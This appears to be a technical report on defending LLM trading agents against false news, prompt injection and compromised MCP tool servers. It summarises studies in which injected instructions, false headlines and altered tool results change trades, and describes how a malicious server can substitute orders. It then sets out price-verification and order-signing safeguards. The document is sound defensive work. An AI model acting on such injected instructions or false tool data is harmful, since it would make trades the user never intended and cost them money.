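The fake headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents that responded like DeepSeek, 92% of runs with 200, and 100% of runs with 300. With 400 agents, the price fell by almost 10% and the agents' owners lost about 5% of their holdings, because the agents sold faster than other traders could buy. No headline run with 200 or 400 agents triggered the pause that US exchanges impose after large price moves. Trading freezes and loss limits outside the language model prevented the crashes.

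*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* tested several of its assumptions. In a smaller set of runs, Luna made live decisions after the headline instead of following its earlier answers, and the market crashed about as often. Varying the timing of decisions had a larger effect. When agents decided at different intervals, between one and ten minutes apart, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

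Each simulated investor held $30,000 of the same stock, far more than the average of about $1,700 in Robinhood's agentic accounts. It would take roughly 3,500 average accounts, all fully invested in one thinly traded stock, to hold as much as 200 simulated investors. The study estimates that 1,500 agents could crash a market five times as deep, and compares that number with 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But those agents' $45 million of shares would equal about 18% of the total value of Robinhood's agentic accounts.

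The models in the experiment received accurate prices and a false headline, and they had no tools to check the headline. Neither part of the experiment involved a compromised MCP server. The results show how some models trade on false news, but not whether the same models would notice a false quote or confirmation.

### False information compared with injected instructions

Two studies tested false information and prompt injection on the same trading systems, and their results point in different directions:

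| Study | System | Decisions changed by false information | Decisions changed by injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One agent using GPT-4o-mini, 15 US stocks | 62% | 14% |
| Na and colleagues | A team of agents using GPT-4.1 models, four US stocks and bitcoin | 19–22% | 24–30% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Wang and Saxena counted any change in the action or quantity, while Na and colleagues counted only changes to the action the attacker wanted. In the team experiment, false articles made up only 10% of the news, and other agents reviewed the first agent's conclusions before the trade. The injected instructions came through social media posts, while the false information came through news articles. The difference between the two attacks on the team was not statistically significant.

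Wang and Saxena's result for injected instructions includes attempts to misuse tools, which their agent didn't have. Without those attempts, the rate rises from 14% to 16%. The gap remains large, but it was measured on an older, inexpensive model with a strict trading policy.

The closest equivalent to false market data in these experiments was a panel of invented technical indicators (figures that traders calculate from past prices). The panel changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12% when it would have bought. The genuine indicators were still in the agent's context, so it could check the false ones against them. A compromised price tool could replace the genuine figures.

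More capable models were not consistently safer. On five stocks, the fake panel changed 20% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, none of GPT-4o's and 60% of GPT-5's. The samples were small, with three runs per stock, but GPT-5 was also vulnerable to other false information. Across the five attacks in that test, it changed its decision 45% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o.

The way researchers present false information can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item that Wang and Saxena added in a block marked as adversarial. When they put the same items at the start of the news as ordinary headlines, Claude changed 46% of its decisions. Three other models changed 60–72% of theirs. A real attacker would not label the false item, so the second test is more realistic.

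The importance of a named source is less clear. In one of Wang and Saxena's tests, a report that a chief executive had been arrested always changed the agent's decision, but it never did when the researchers removed the source or the urgent wording. That test used one stock and five runs per version. The accounting headline in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* named no source, but two of the three models still sold every time. A rule to ignore unsourced news might therefore block some attacks, but the models do not reliably apply such a rule themselves.

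Using several agents helped only in some arrangements. Wang and Saxena found that false information changed 75% of a single agent's decisions in one test. The rate fell to 9% when three analysts reported separately to an agent that combined their findings for the trader. It was still 74% when the analysts debated with one another, which made the false claim look like a consensus.

Na and colleagues found no arrangement that was always safe. A majority vote helped only while the misled agents were in the minority, and an attacker who controlled the final decision-maker could bypass everyone else. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) also studied teams in which analysts pass their findings to a coordinator. Its attacks entered only through the evidence the agents read. According to Wang and Saxena's summary, a suitable team structure and instructions to the coordinator reduced the attacks'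 effect. But if every analyst reads prices from the same compromised server, they all receive the same false price.

### Current models and false tool results

Tests outside finance offer better evidence of how newer models treat false results from tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tested 14 models with a web search tool, a second language model that summarised documents, and a tool that ran code. The researchers replaced correct results with plausible errors but did not add instructions. The models repeated the false information in their final answers at these average rates:

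| Tool | False results repeated |
|---|---|
| Web search | 68% |
| Document summaries from another model | 40% |
| Code execution | 36% |

A smaller web search test covered GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Each repeated the false answer about half the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they repeated the false answer 33–40% of the time.

Models were more likely to accept false search results about facts that change quickly. Share prices change much faster than the facts in the test, so models may accept false price quotes even more readily, although the experiment did not test this.

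Six models also had to retrieve a fact with one tool and use it in a calculation with another, which resembles calculating the size of an order. With correct tool results, they completed more than 98% of the tasks. When both tools returned errors, accuracy fell to 20–26%.

In tests of six models, instructions to verify conflicting results reduced the use of false search results from 75% to 70%, and of false code results from 40% to 30%, without much loss of accuracy when the tools worked properly. Labels that marked search results as unreliable had a similarly small effect. In the main tests, only 4% of the final answers that repeated false search or code results included a warning to the user about a conflict.

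These experiments did not involve trades, and a model might be more careful when money is at stake. They also did not test the newest models. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, the open-source program TradingAgents now uses GPT-6 Sol by default, which is newer than any OpenAI model tested.

### MCP attacks on financial tasks

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on tasks that used real MCP servers. Its 245 attacks included 53 on financial analysis tasks. On average, 47% of the financial attacks succeeded, the highest rate among the five subject areas. The success rate ranged from 34% against Qwen3-235B to 57% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and was 45% against GPT-5.

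In one example, a user asked about holdings in Johnson & Johnson, but a compromised tool definition changed the ticker to Tesla's. The agent planned the task correctly but then looked up the wrong company. These tasks involved analysis, not trading.

The 47% combines attacks that put instructions in tool descriptions or results with attacks that changed data or messages directly. Across all five subject areas, attacks on the host succeeded 82% of the time. These included changing the user's request and altering tool results before the model received them, so their success is partly a failure of the surrounding software. Most attacks through tool descriptions succeeded an average of 19% of the time, but those that redirected the agent to another tool succeeded 71% of the time.

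Zong and colleagues also added a safety warning to the user's request. The warning reduced the attacks' overall success rate from 39.9% to 38.7%, which was not statistically significant. It helped against attempts to steal passwords or run malicious code, but made some attacks on tool selection more successful.

Other MCP benchmarks cover parts of the problem. *FinMCP-Bench* (2026) measures how well models use financial tools, including on tasks that require several, but a high score doesn't show that a model can detect a false result. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) tested four older OpenAI models on attacks that included malicious tool descriptions and injections through images and other media. The study had 2,592 planned runs and compared ordinary servers with versions that had stronger security checks.

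*MCPShield* (2026) used a malicious finance server that offered normal account tools alongside one for unauthorised transfers. It also tested a weather server that switched to malicious tools at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth successful calls. Neither server tests whether an agent can recognise that an ordinary share purchase has become a different purchase.

### The missing test of altered orders

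The closest evidence on altered orders comes from software that changes tool calls by accident. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) tested whether commands passed unchanged through 22 MCP servers and 10 harnesses (the programs that run a model's tool calls). Every harness and 10 of the servers changed at least one call.

Some changes caused errors, but others went unnoticed. One server that fetches web pages replaced backslashes in addresses with forward slashes and reported success. Its tool description did not mention this substitution.

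These figures show that a server can change a request and still report success, even if it isn't malicious. They don't measure how often a brokerage server might alter an order, because the tests included no malicious servers or trading commands.

A direct test would need a simulated broker with its own record of orders. The compromised server could replace a request for 10 shares of ABC with an order for 100 shares of XYZ, then report that the ABC purchase had filled. Researchers could compare agents that receive only the server's report with agents that can also read the broker's record, and count how often each group detects the substitution before placing another trade.

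## Checking whether a price is true

Since language models often accept false tool results, the software around the model has to test prices. Suppose XYZ's true ask is $50.02 and an attacker can make the data tool return any number. The host can run six kinds of test, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What a pass establishes | Cost | A falsehood that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The ask is a positive number | Almost none | $45.02 |
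| Plausible range | The ask is between limits such as $40 and $60 | Someone must keep the limits current | $45.02 |
| Timestamp | The server reports a recent time | Trading stops when a feed freezes | This morning's price with the current time |
| Recent prices | The price hasn't jumped | False alarms when the market really jumps | A price that drifts away in small steps |
| Other sources | Most sources roughly agree | Extra requests and perhaps subscriptions | A false price from a supplier that most of the sources use |
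| Signature | A known signer issued exactly this data | Usually a paid feed, and software to check it | A signed price that is wrong or old |

The first three checks take so little work that there is no good reason for a host to omit them. They catch many accidental errors, but an attacker who knows about them can easily make a false price pass all three.

### Format, range and time

An output schema performs the format test. A range test adds limits, which the user or host should set, not the server. Range tests are most useful for catching errors of unit or scale. On 15 February 2026, the lending platform Moonwell began valuing the token cbETH at about $1.12 instead of about $2,200, ForkLog reported. The software had given the token's price in ether without converting it to dollars. The platform lost $1.78 million. A rule that cbETH must cost at least $500 would have caught the error.

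A badly maintained limit can do damage. The lending platform Aave caps the exchange rate of wstETH, a token that slowly gains value against another called stETH, so that nobody can borrow against a sudden false rise. It calculates the cap from a reference rate and the date of that rate. Aave's *Post-Mortem* describes how an update in March 2026 moved the date forward in full, while another safety rule let the reference rate rise only part of the way. The cap was then about 2.85% below the true exchange rate, and the platform used the cap as the price. This triggered the forced sale of about $26 million of collateral from 34 accounts. A trading agent's host should therefore stop when a price fails a range test, rather than substitute the limit for the price.

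For the timestamp test, the host subtracts the time on the quote from its own clock and rejects any quote older than, say, five seconds. This catches an uncompromised server whose feed has frozen. It doesn't catch a compromised server that puts the current time on an old price, because the server supplies the timestamp in the tool result along with the price.

Even an accurate timestamp can be misread. Chainlink, a network that supplies prices to blockchain programs, publishes reports on US shares, each with a bid, an ask and a price midway between them. The *Report Schema* warns that the "last seen" time applies only to the midway price, so the bid and ask may be older. It also warns developers not to infer from any timestamp that the market is open. A separate field gives the trading session, such as regular hours, overnight or closed.

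A strict time limit stops the agent from trading during an outage. On 22 May 2026, a core service of Pyth, another price network, failed completely on Ethereum, Solana and more than a dozen other blockchains, according to Pingoru's *Pyth Network incident* (2026). An agent that relied on that service would have had to wait or find another source. An agent that waits to buy misses a purchase at worst, but one that needs to sell in a falling market may lose much more.

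### Comparison with recent prices

A deviation test compares the new price with a reference price. It raises an alarm if:

**|p − m| / m > t**

Here *p* is the new price, *m* is the reference price and *t* is a threshold. If the reference for XYZ is $50.02 and the tool returns $45.02, the deviation is $5 / $50.02, or about 10%. With *t* at 0.5%, the host rejects the quote. It would accept $50.12, which deviates by 0.2%.

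The two prices being compared must be of the same kind. If a thinly traded share has a bid of $49 and an ask of $51, its ask is 2% above the midpoint, and comparing the ask with the midpoint would raise an alarm every time. Prices in different currencies must be converted first, and the exchange rate should not come from the tool under suspicion.

The simplest reference for checking a new quote is the last price the host accepted. This stops a sudden false crash like the one in *TradeTrap*, but an attacker can move the price in small steps. If each quote is 0.4% higher than the last, every quote passes a 0.5% threshold. After 25 quotes, the tool reports about $55.27 for a $50.02 share. Also comparing each quote with the price an hour earlier would expose this drift, but true prices move further in an hour too, so that comparison needs a higher threshold. If the attacker has controlled the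 tool from the start, all the stored prices may be false.

### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold stops small distortions but raises more false alarms. Consider an agent that makes 20 trades of $10,000 a day, with *t* at 0.5%. A 0.4% distortion passes every time, and it costs at most:

20 × $10,000 × 0.004 = $800 a day

The loss reaches $800 a day only if every trade fills at the distorted price and each distortion goes against the user, which is unlikely in a deep market. Still, the maximum loss over 250 trading days is $200,000, and no single trade would look suspicious. A threshold of 0.1% would cut the maximum to $200 a day.

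Some real markets would constantly trigger such a low threshold. *DORA* (Chakka, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design for a price network and tests how often enough prices agree to form the majority its method needs. The test used bitcoin prices from seven exchanges over 30 days that included the collapse of FTX, one of the seven. When bitcoin averaged about $19,605, enough prices were within $25 of one another (0.13% of the price) in 93% of rounds and within $53 (0.27%) in 99%. A 0.5% threshold would leave some room for ordinary disagreement between exchanges, at least for an asset as heavily traded as bitcoin.

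During sharp movements, true prices fail much looser tests. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Validity Is Not Enough* that ether's price on one exchange changed by 10.59% within 13 Ethereum blocks, or about two and a half minutes. Berkshire Hathaway's shares rose by 14.5% in 98 seconds when trading resumed after the error of June 2024. A test that allowed a 5% difference from the price just before either movement would have raised a false alarm. A 15% threshold would have accepted both, but it would also accept distortions worth up to $30,000 a day to an attacker in the example above. Chainlink's *Handling Market Events (v11)* notes that news arriving while an exchange is closed can cause a similar jump at the next opening.

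A host can avoid part of this trade-off by checking another source when an alarm goes off. If XYZ has really fallen by 10%, the other source should show the fall too, and the agent can go ahead with little delay. If only the suspected tool shows it, the host can block the trade. The host can then set a low threshold for these checks, because a false alarm leads to one extra request instead of a missed sale.

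### Comparison across sources

The second price must come through an independent channel, a route that the suspected tool can't read or change. With two sources, the host can detect a disagreement but can't tell which source is wrong. The usual solution is to collect at least three prices and take the median, the middle value after sorting.

If there are 2*f* + 1 sources and at most *f* of them are false, the median price must lie between the lowest and highest honest prices. When the prices are sorted, the median has *f* prices above it and *f* below. If it were higher than every honest price, then it and the *f* prices above it would all be false. That would make *f* + 1 false prices, one more than the assumption allows. The same argument applies if the median were lower than every honest price.

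Suppose three sources give $100.02, $100.05 and $61.00 for the same share. Here *f* is 1, and the median is $100.02. The average would be $87.02, because an attacker who controls one price can move the average by any amount. In the records that Zhai and colleagues studied, two of the 31 computers in Chainlink's ether network once reported a price of about $27 billion. The others reported between $3,862 and $3,892, so the median was unaffected.

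Even with this guarantee, an attacker can shift the median. If the third source had reported $200 instead of $61, the median would have been $100.05, and the attacker would have gained three cents. The possible gain grows when honest sources disagree. Zhai and colleagues examined more than 84,000 reports from the ether network. In one report, the apparently honest prices ranged from $3,076.76 to $3,510.31, a gap of 13.13% of the median. In a simulation that replayed this history, ten dishonest computers out of 31 could shift the reported price by up to 8.47%. They gave extreme values and, when one of them was assembling the report, left out honest prices that would have limited the shift.

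An uncompromised host won't leave prices out of its own comparison, but sources may fail to answer. If up to *f* sources may give no answer or a false one, the host needs 3*f* + 1 sources to be sure of 2*f* + 1 answers. It should also count the answers it receives each time. Synthetix said its system normally discarded outlying prices, but this failed in the 2019 Korean won incident because an earlier outage had left only two sources. The software averaged the true price and the false one. A rule to stop trading when fewer than three sources answered would have prevented the loss.

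Extra sources need not add much delay, since the host can query them all at once and wait for the slowest. But prices that arrive a few seconds apart may differ even when every source is honest, so the host's threshold has to allow for that. *Delphi* (2024) allows honest bitcoin prices to differ by up to $2,000, an upper limit for rare conditions. In the study by Chakka and colleagues, $53 was enough to cover 99% of rounds. A trading agent that routinely accepted a $2,000 difference would be easy to cheat.

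### Sources that share a supplier

Now suppose two of the three sources buy their prices from the same supplier, and an attacker has compromised that supplier. The host receives $100.02, $61.00 and $61.00. The median is $61.00, and the host may reject the one accurate source as an outlier. The calculation is correct, but the guarantee no longer applies because it allows for only one false source and here two are false.

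The number of companies or MCP servers an agent uses is therefore a poor measure of how many independent sources it has. Three tools with different names may resell one vendor's data, run on one hosting service or depend on one software library. A network with many signers can also rely on a single supplier. Chainlink's *DataLink Architecture (Pull Delivery)* describes a service in which many computers fetch data from one provider's server, agree on what they received and sign it. Their agreement shows that the provider sent them all the same number, but it isn't evidence that a second provider would have sent it too.

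A user can ask each vendor where its prices come from and compare the feeds' past failures. Two feeds that freeze in the same second, or make the same odd mistake, probably share a supplier, but feeds that have never failed together may share one too. A reasonable set for US shares is one quote from the broker, one from an unrelated data vendor and one from a signed feed, each arriving over its own connection, because a third-party MCP server that carries all three can change them all.

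Independent sources also can't expose a price that someone has moved by trading, as the Mango Markets trader did.

### Signed price feeds

A digital signature provides evidence of a price's provenance, meaning who produced it and whether anyone changed it on the way. An MCP server that lacks the signing key cannot alter a signed price without invalidating the signature. Ideally, the exchange where the trades take place would sign the price, but Chakka and colleagues observe that most data sources don't sign their data. A price network that collects data from several providers often signs it instead.

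A signed price would reach a trading agent like this:

1. Data providers supply prices for XYZ to the network.
2. The network's computers combine the prices and sign a report that identifies the asset, the price and the time.
3. The MCP server fetches the report and returns it to the client with the signatures attached.
4. The client checks the signatures against a list of authorised signers that it obtained without the MCP server's help.
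5. The client checks the asset, units, time and trading session, and gives the model the price.

The client has to perform the fourth step. If the MCP server checks the signatures and returns only the word "verified", a compromised server can return the same word with a false price. The client also needs a trustworthy copy of the signers' public keys, as it does for signed tool definitions.

Chainlink and Pyth both offer signed prices, with different routes from the market to the signature. These are their main services for frequent updates, Chainlink Data Streams and Pyth Pro:

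| | Chainlink Data Streams | Pyth Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies prices | Many data providers | Publishers, each with permission to update certain prices |
| How prices reach the signers | The network's computers fetch them | A relay service run by one company, Douro Labs, passes them on |
| How the network combines them | Its computers agree on a report | Computers called routers each take the median |
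| Who checks signatures | A program on the blockchain, or the user's software on some networks | A program on the blockchain, or the user's software with that program's list of signers |
| Market hours | A status field | A session field |

Chainlink's *Data Streams Architecture* says the check guarantees that nobody has altered the report since the network agreed on it. The check does not catch errors that entered before then. Pyth Network's *How Pyth Pro Works* describes a design in which all routers read the same stream of messages from the relay service and compute the same result. An intruder who could alter that stream might therefore obtain genuine signatures from every router on the same false median. Publishers can choose to sign the data they send, but according to the documentation, the relay service itself checks those signatures.

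Pyth has also reduced the number of signatures that its older service, Pyth Core, requires. Until 26 August 2026, a blockchain program accepted a price if 13 of the 19 computers in a separate network, Wormhole, had signed it. It now accepts a price signed by three of five Pyth routers. An attacker therefore needs to steal three keys instead of 13 to forge a price, though the difficulty also depends on how well each operator guards its key.

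Attackers can also target the list of signers. A reply in Pyth Network's *Off-chain price feeds* explains that the authoritative list for Pyth Pro is in the program on the blockchain, so a client that checks signatures itself has to read the list through a blockchain node it trusts. Zellic's *Pyth Lazer*, a security audit of a version of that program, found that a single top-level account could add or remove signers. Whoever controls such an account can make their own signature count as genuine.

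For reports from a separate Chainlink product, a client can do the whole check. According to Chainlink's *Verifying CRE Reports Offchain*, the client reads the authorised signers and the number *f* from a registry on Ethereum, then requires at least *f* + 1 valid signatures on the exact report. If no more than *f* signers are dishonest, at least one honest signer must have signed it.

Signed data can cost more than a small account can justify. Pyth Network's *The Pyth Core Upgrade* lists monthly prices of $5,000 for US shares, $2,500 for crypto and $10,000 for all asset types. Each fee exceeds the balance of an average agentic account at Robinhood, so the expense makes sense for a broker or a host with many customers, but not for a single customer. Checking a signature is cheap by comparison. Chainlink's *Onchain report verification (EVM chains)* says Chainlink charges a subscription with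 no fee per report, although a check on the blockchain still incurs the network's transaction fee.

### Genuine signatures on wrong or old prices

A valid signature shows who issued a price, but the price can still be wrong. Synthetix's *Update on XAG pricing incident* describes how Chainlink's silver feed published a wrong price because of human error, not an attack. The price would have passed a signature check, but comparing it with another silver price could have exposed the error.

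The client can also misread a correct price. In an example from Pyth Network's *Best Practices*, the feed gives the price of Apple shares as the whole number 12276250 with an exponent of −5, which means 12276250 × 10⁻⁵, or $122.7625. A client that assumed four decimal places would read about $1,227.63, and the signature would still be valid. A compromised tool could also answer a question about XYZ with a genuine signed report for another company, so the client has to compare the asset identifier in the report with the one it asked for.

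A price's signature stays valid after the price goes out of date. Pyth's checking function tests the signature and fee but not the age, so the developer has to add an age check. The timestamp is useful evidence for that check because a compromised MCP server can't change the time on a signed report without invalidating the signature.

The server can still choose among recent reports. Suppose the client accepts prices up to ten seconds old and the feed issues a signed price every 200 milliseconds. The server then has about 50 genuine prices and can deliver the one that best suits the attacker. Pyth warns developers of blockchain programs about the same problem, since their users can pick which signed price to submit. The choice is worth little in a quiet market, but the 50 prices may differ by several per cent during a crash.

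Pyth's remedy for delayed trades would also work for an agent. The client fixes the time of the price before anyone can know the price. If the agent asks for a price 130 milliseconds after noon, the client rounds up to the next 200-millisecond mark and accepts only the signed report for that time. The server can deliver that report or refuse, but it can't substitute one that suits the attacker better. The client has to wait a fraction of a second, and it must treat a refusal as a failed check.

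Some prices are delayed by design. Chainlink's *Developer Responsibilities* notes that its prices for UK exchange-traded funds may arrive 15 minutes late. The same page makes developers responsible for data-quality checks and emergency stops, so even a user who pays for signed data needs the range, time and deviation tests.

Pyth also publishes a confidence interval, which can help in choosing a threshold. Pyth Network's *Understanding Price Data* explains that the service pools the publishers' prices, bids and asks, finds the 25th and 75th percentiles, and reports the larger of their distances from the median price. In the Apple example the interval is 1.5 cents, or about 0.01% of the price. An agent could pause when that percentage becomes unusually high. But the interval measures disagreement among publishers, so it will be narrow if most of them repeat the same false number. Pyth also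 labels the field experimental and does not yet include it in its automated quality checks.

### Proofs of what a web server sent

Many price sources send data over ordinary web connections without signing it. TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses, protects the data in transit and lets the MCP server confirm that it has reached the vendor's real website. But the MCP server cannot prove to anyone else what the vendor sent. Once the connection opens, both ends share the same secret keys, so the server could forge an answer that looks as genuine as the real one.

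TLSNotary, an open-source project, solves this by involving a second party in the connection. In outline, a proof for an XYZ quote would work as follows:

1. The MCP server connects to the vendor's website together with a verifier. They create the secret keys jointly, so that neither holds a complete key.
2. They send the request and process the encrypted answer through a joint calculation. The vendor sees an ordinary connection and doesn't have to change anything.
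3. The MCP server commits to its record of the answer before it could have the complete keys, so it can't write a different answer afterwards.
4. The MCP server reveals the price and can hide private parts of the exchange, such as its password for the vendor.
5. The verifier checks that the revealed part matches the record and that the website had a valid certificate.

The verifier can be the user's own client or an outside service, called a notary, which signs the result for the client to check. If the attacker runs both the MCP server and the notary, the attacker can combine the keys and forge an answer. The client must therefore act as verifier itself or choose a notary that the tool's operator doesn't control.

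DECO, a related research protocol, also works with unmodified websites. It can prove a statement about hidden data, for example that an account balance is above a certain amount, without revealing the balance. Town Crier, an earlier research system, instead fetched web data with a program running in a processor's isolated memory. Its proof depends on remote attestation, so the user has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the program.

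All these proofs establish what a particular website sent, and the website may be wrong. The MCP server may also have asked for the wrong share or reused an old proof. If the server can hide parts of the website's answer, a compromised server could reveal the number and conceal a label such as "delayed 15 minutes" or "price in pence". The client should require the symbol, currency, time and any such label to be visible.

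The joint calculation in TLSNotary uses far more data than an ordinary request and can take seconds, so it is a poor fit for an agent that trades on rapid price changes. It is also unnecessary if the client can contact the vendor directly, because an ordinary TLS connection gives the client the same assurance. The proofs are most useful when the tool's operator has the only subscription to the vendor's data, or when an auditor wants to check later which price the agent received.

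### Why the comparison belongs outside the model

A model can sometimes recognise an odd price. It may know that a large company's shares rarely fall by 60% in a day, or notice that none of the news it has read mentions a supposed crash. But its training data is months old, so it has no independent current price to compare with. No published study seems to measure how reliably models tell false quotes from true ones. Related evidence is discouraging. The *TradeTrap* agent treated a false crash as a bargain, and instructions to verify conflicting results helped other models only slightly.

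The model also reads text that the attacker may have written. A compromised tool can return a false price with an explanation, such as a stock split that supposedly halved the share price, and the model may accept it. A price check written in ordinary code doesn't use the explanation and gives the same answer each time for the same numbers. A developer can also run it on data from past market crashes to count its false alarms before any money is at stake.

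A basic version for a purchase takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
def may_buy(quote, references, now):
    age = now - quote.time
    if not 0 <= age <= MAX_AGE:
        return False      # too old, or dated in the future
    if len(references) < 3:
        return False      # too few sources answered
    m = median(references)
    return abs(quote.ask - m) / m <= T
```

The code should run in the host, between the model and the order tool, and should fetch the reference prices through its own connections. If it took them from the model's context, a false price there could corrupt both sides of the comparison. It should also test the order's limit price against *m*, because the model may choose a bad limit even after reading a good quote. DeepBook Margin, a lending program on the Sui blockchain, does part of this checking in its own code. According to Sui's *Oracle Safety*, it sets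 a maximum age for prices and treats any older price as a hard failure.

Developers can get this code wrong too. Moonwell's missing multiplication was a bug in ordinary software, and ForkLog reported that an auditor linked it to code written with Claude Opus 4.6. Someone other than the code's author should review the units, the thresholds and what the code does when a source fails.

The host must also ensure that the model acts on the price that passed. Because a result's text can contradict its structured data, the host should discard the server's text and write a new line from the checked number. The host can pause an order and ask the user if the model flags a passing price as suspicious, but it should not release an order whose price failed, whatever the model outputs.

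## Checking that the order executed is the order requested

Once an order passes the price checks, the host sends it to a server that can still change it. An approval prompt or a simulation might reveal the change before the trade, and a signature can let the broker reject an altered order. Otherwise the user has to find the change afterwards in the broker's records.

### Where the user approves the order

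An approval prompt shows the order at one point on its way to the market, and any software that handles the order after that point can alter it. Suppose the agent requests 10 shares of ABC and the compromised server buys 100 shares of XYZ instead, as in the earlier example. What the user sees depends on where the prompt appears:

| Where the prompt appears | What the user sees | What it can catch |
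|---|---|---|
| In the host, before the tool call | 10 ABC | A wrong request by the model |
| In the host, with a question the server wrote | Whatever the server puts in the question | Nothing, if the server is compromised |
| In the broker's app, after the order arrives | 100 XYZ | Changes by the host or the server |

The prompt in the broker's app is the most useful because the broker can hold the order until the user approves it and then execute that same order. A prompt in the host is still useful because it lets the user catch a purchase of XYZ that another tool misled the model into requesting.

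A preview from the server does not guarantee that the order will be executed as shown, because a compromised server can simulate one order and place another. A server could give each preview a reference number and place only orders that come with one. This would stop the model or the host from changing the order after the preview, but it would not stop a compromised server from doing so.

### Robinhood's review tool and approval setting

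Robinhood's published tool list for outside agents puts `review_equity_order` and `place_equity_order` on one server, which Robinhood runs, so the preview is as trustworthy as the broker. The greater risk is the software between the customer and Robinhood. A compromised host could request a preview for ABC, show it to the customer, and then place an order for XYZ. Robinhood's launch announcement also promised previews only "when appropriate", so customers can't count on one for every order.

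The agents inside Robinhood's app now require the customer's approval for each trade by default. According to the company's announcement of those agents (Robinhood, 2026), customers see the setting during setup and can change it at any time. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reports the same default. Roberts describes the confirmation step as opt-in, but Robinhood's product page matches the announcement.

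Customers who connect an outside agent through MCP may not have this protection. Finder reports that Robinhood is still introducing approvals for MCP accounts and that some customers don't have them yet. Finder also says the outside agent shows the order details. If the approval prompt appears in the agent's own chat window, a compromised host can display an order for ABC and send one for XYZ.

Approvals also take up the customer's time. Finder reports about 200,000 agentic accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades, or roughly $8,000 per account. At $500 an order, that is 16 orders per customer since May, few enough to read one by one. Scheduled trading could produce far more. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which the company wrote for employees testing the in-app agent before release, allowed automations to run as often as every minute, or 390 times in a regular US trading day, and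 each run could place several trades. Few customers would read that many prompts, and someone who wants an agent to trade overnight will probably turn approvals off.

Software can also hold orders back without asking anyone. FinAgent Orchestration, the hosted service that trades through customers' Robinhood accounts, has two switches that the model can't change. One enables live trading for a particular agent, and the other for the whole server. If the server's switch is off, which is the default, Robinhood still reviews each proposed order but the service records it as skipped. This prevents a model from trading before anyone intended it to, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest operator, because the operator's software writes the orders it submits.

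### Simulating a blockchain transaction

A blockchain allows a stronger preview because the whole transaction exists before anyone signs it. A node can run that exact transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current data and report which tokens would enter and leave the wallet. For the earlier sale of 10 tokens worth $2,000 each, the simulation would show 10 tokens leaving and $19,802 arriving, before fees.

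To use a simulation as a check on a compromised server, the client has to keep the signing key away from it:

1. The server builds the transaction but does not sign it.
2. The client sends the unsigned transaction to a node that the server's operator doesn't control.
3. The client compares the simulated result with the agent's request, including the token, the amount and the address that receives the proceeds.
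4. A separate wallet signs the transaction that the client simulated.

If the server holds the key, it can provide one transaction for simulation and sign a different one. The client should identify tokens by their blockchain addresses, because anyone can create a token with a familiar name.

The result may change between simulation and execution. If a false quote has lowered the minimum to $14,850, the simulation can still show $19,802 because nobody has yet traded ahead of the user. The client therefore has to check the minimum in the transaction as well as the simulated amount. An attacker who controls a program that the transaction uses may also be able to change how that program behaves after the simulation.

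A list of token movements isn't enough either. The transaction that Bybit's signers approved gave the attackers control of the wallet, and they stole the tokens afterwards, so a simulation that showed only token movements would have missed the danger. The client should reject any transaction that replaces the wallet's controlling program or lets another address spend its tokens, unless the user asked for that change.

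### Signing the complete order

A signature can stop a server from altering an order if the server has no access to the signing key and the broker verifies the signature. Software in the host, or on a separate device, would sign a complete order such as this:

```json
{
  "broker": "broker.example",
  "account": "agent-account-1",
  "symbol": "ABC",
  "side": "buy",
  "quantity": "10",
  "type": "limit",
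  "limit_price": "50.00",
  "expires": "2026-12-07T15:31:00Z",
  "nonce": "c41f7b92e05d"
}
```

The server would pass the order and signature to the broker. The broker would verify the signature with a public key that the customer had registered earlier, and would also check the expiry time and nonce. It would reject the order if the server had changed ABC to XYZ.

The signature has to cover every field that matters:

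| Field left out of the signature | What a compromised server could do |
|---|---|
| Asset | Buy XYZ instead of ABC |
| Side | Sell ABC instead of buying it |
| Quantity | Buy 100 shares instead of 10 |
| Order type or limit | Remove the maximum price |
| Destination (an account or blockchain address) | Use other money, or send the tokens to the attacker |
| Expiry | Hold the order until the price suits the attacker |
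| Nonce | Submit the order twice |

The broker must also execute the order it verified. Suppose the server sends the signed ABC order together with unsigned fields that request XYZ. A broker that checks the signature and then reads the unsigned fields will buy the wrong share.

The client and server need the same text to calculate the same hash. If the client signs a price of "50.00" and the server reformats it as "50", a legitimate order will fail the check. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a standard for online shopping, deals with this by requiring software to put data in a fixed format called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme before signing it.

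Signing an order doesn't guarantee that it will be executed. The server can drop it, or delay it until just before it expires. The server can also return a false confirmation, unless the broker signs a receipt that contains the order's hash and the details of each fill. The client could check that receipt with the broker's public key, and the server couldn't forge one. Signing the order doesn't help if the model requested the wrong share or if an attacker controls the host, because the host would sign the wrong order.

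### Wallet signatures and Google's payment mandates

Blockchain wallets already sign orders in much this way. An ordinary Ethereum transaction contains a destination, an amount of ether, data for the program it calls, and a number that increases by one with each transaction the account sends. In a typical swap on a decentralized exchange, the data include the tokens, the quantity, the minimum amount to accept, the address that receives the proceeds, and a deadline. The signature covers all of this, so Ethereum's nodes reject a transaction altered after signing. The transaction number prevents the same transaction from executing twice.

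Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signatures to ordinary purchases. It uses signed authorisations called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to use them. If the user is present, the user approves the final purchase. If not, the user approves a set of limits in advance, and the agent later signs a specific purchase within those limits:

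1. The user approves the limits on a screen run by ordinary software, without a language model. The signed mandates with these limits, called open mandates, include the agent's public key.
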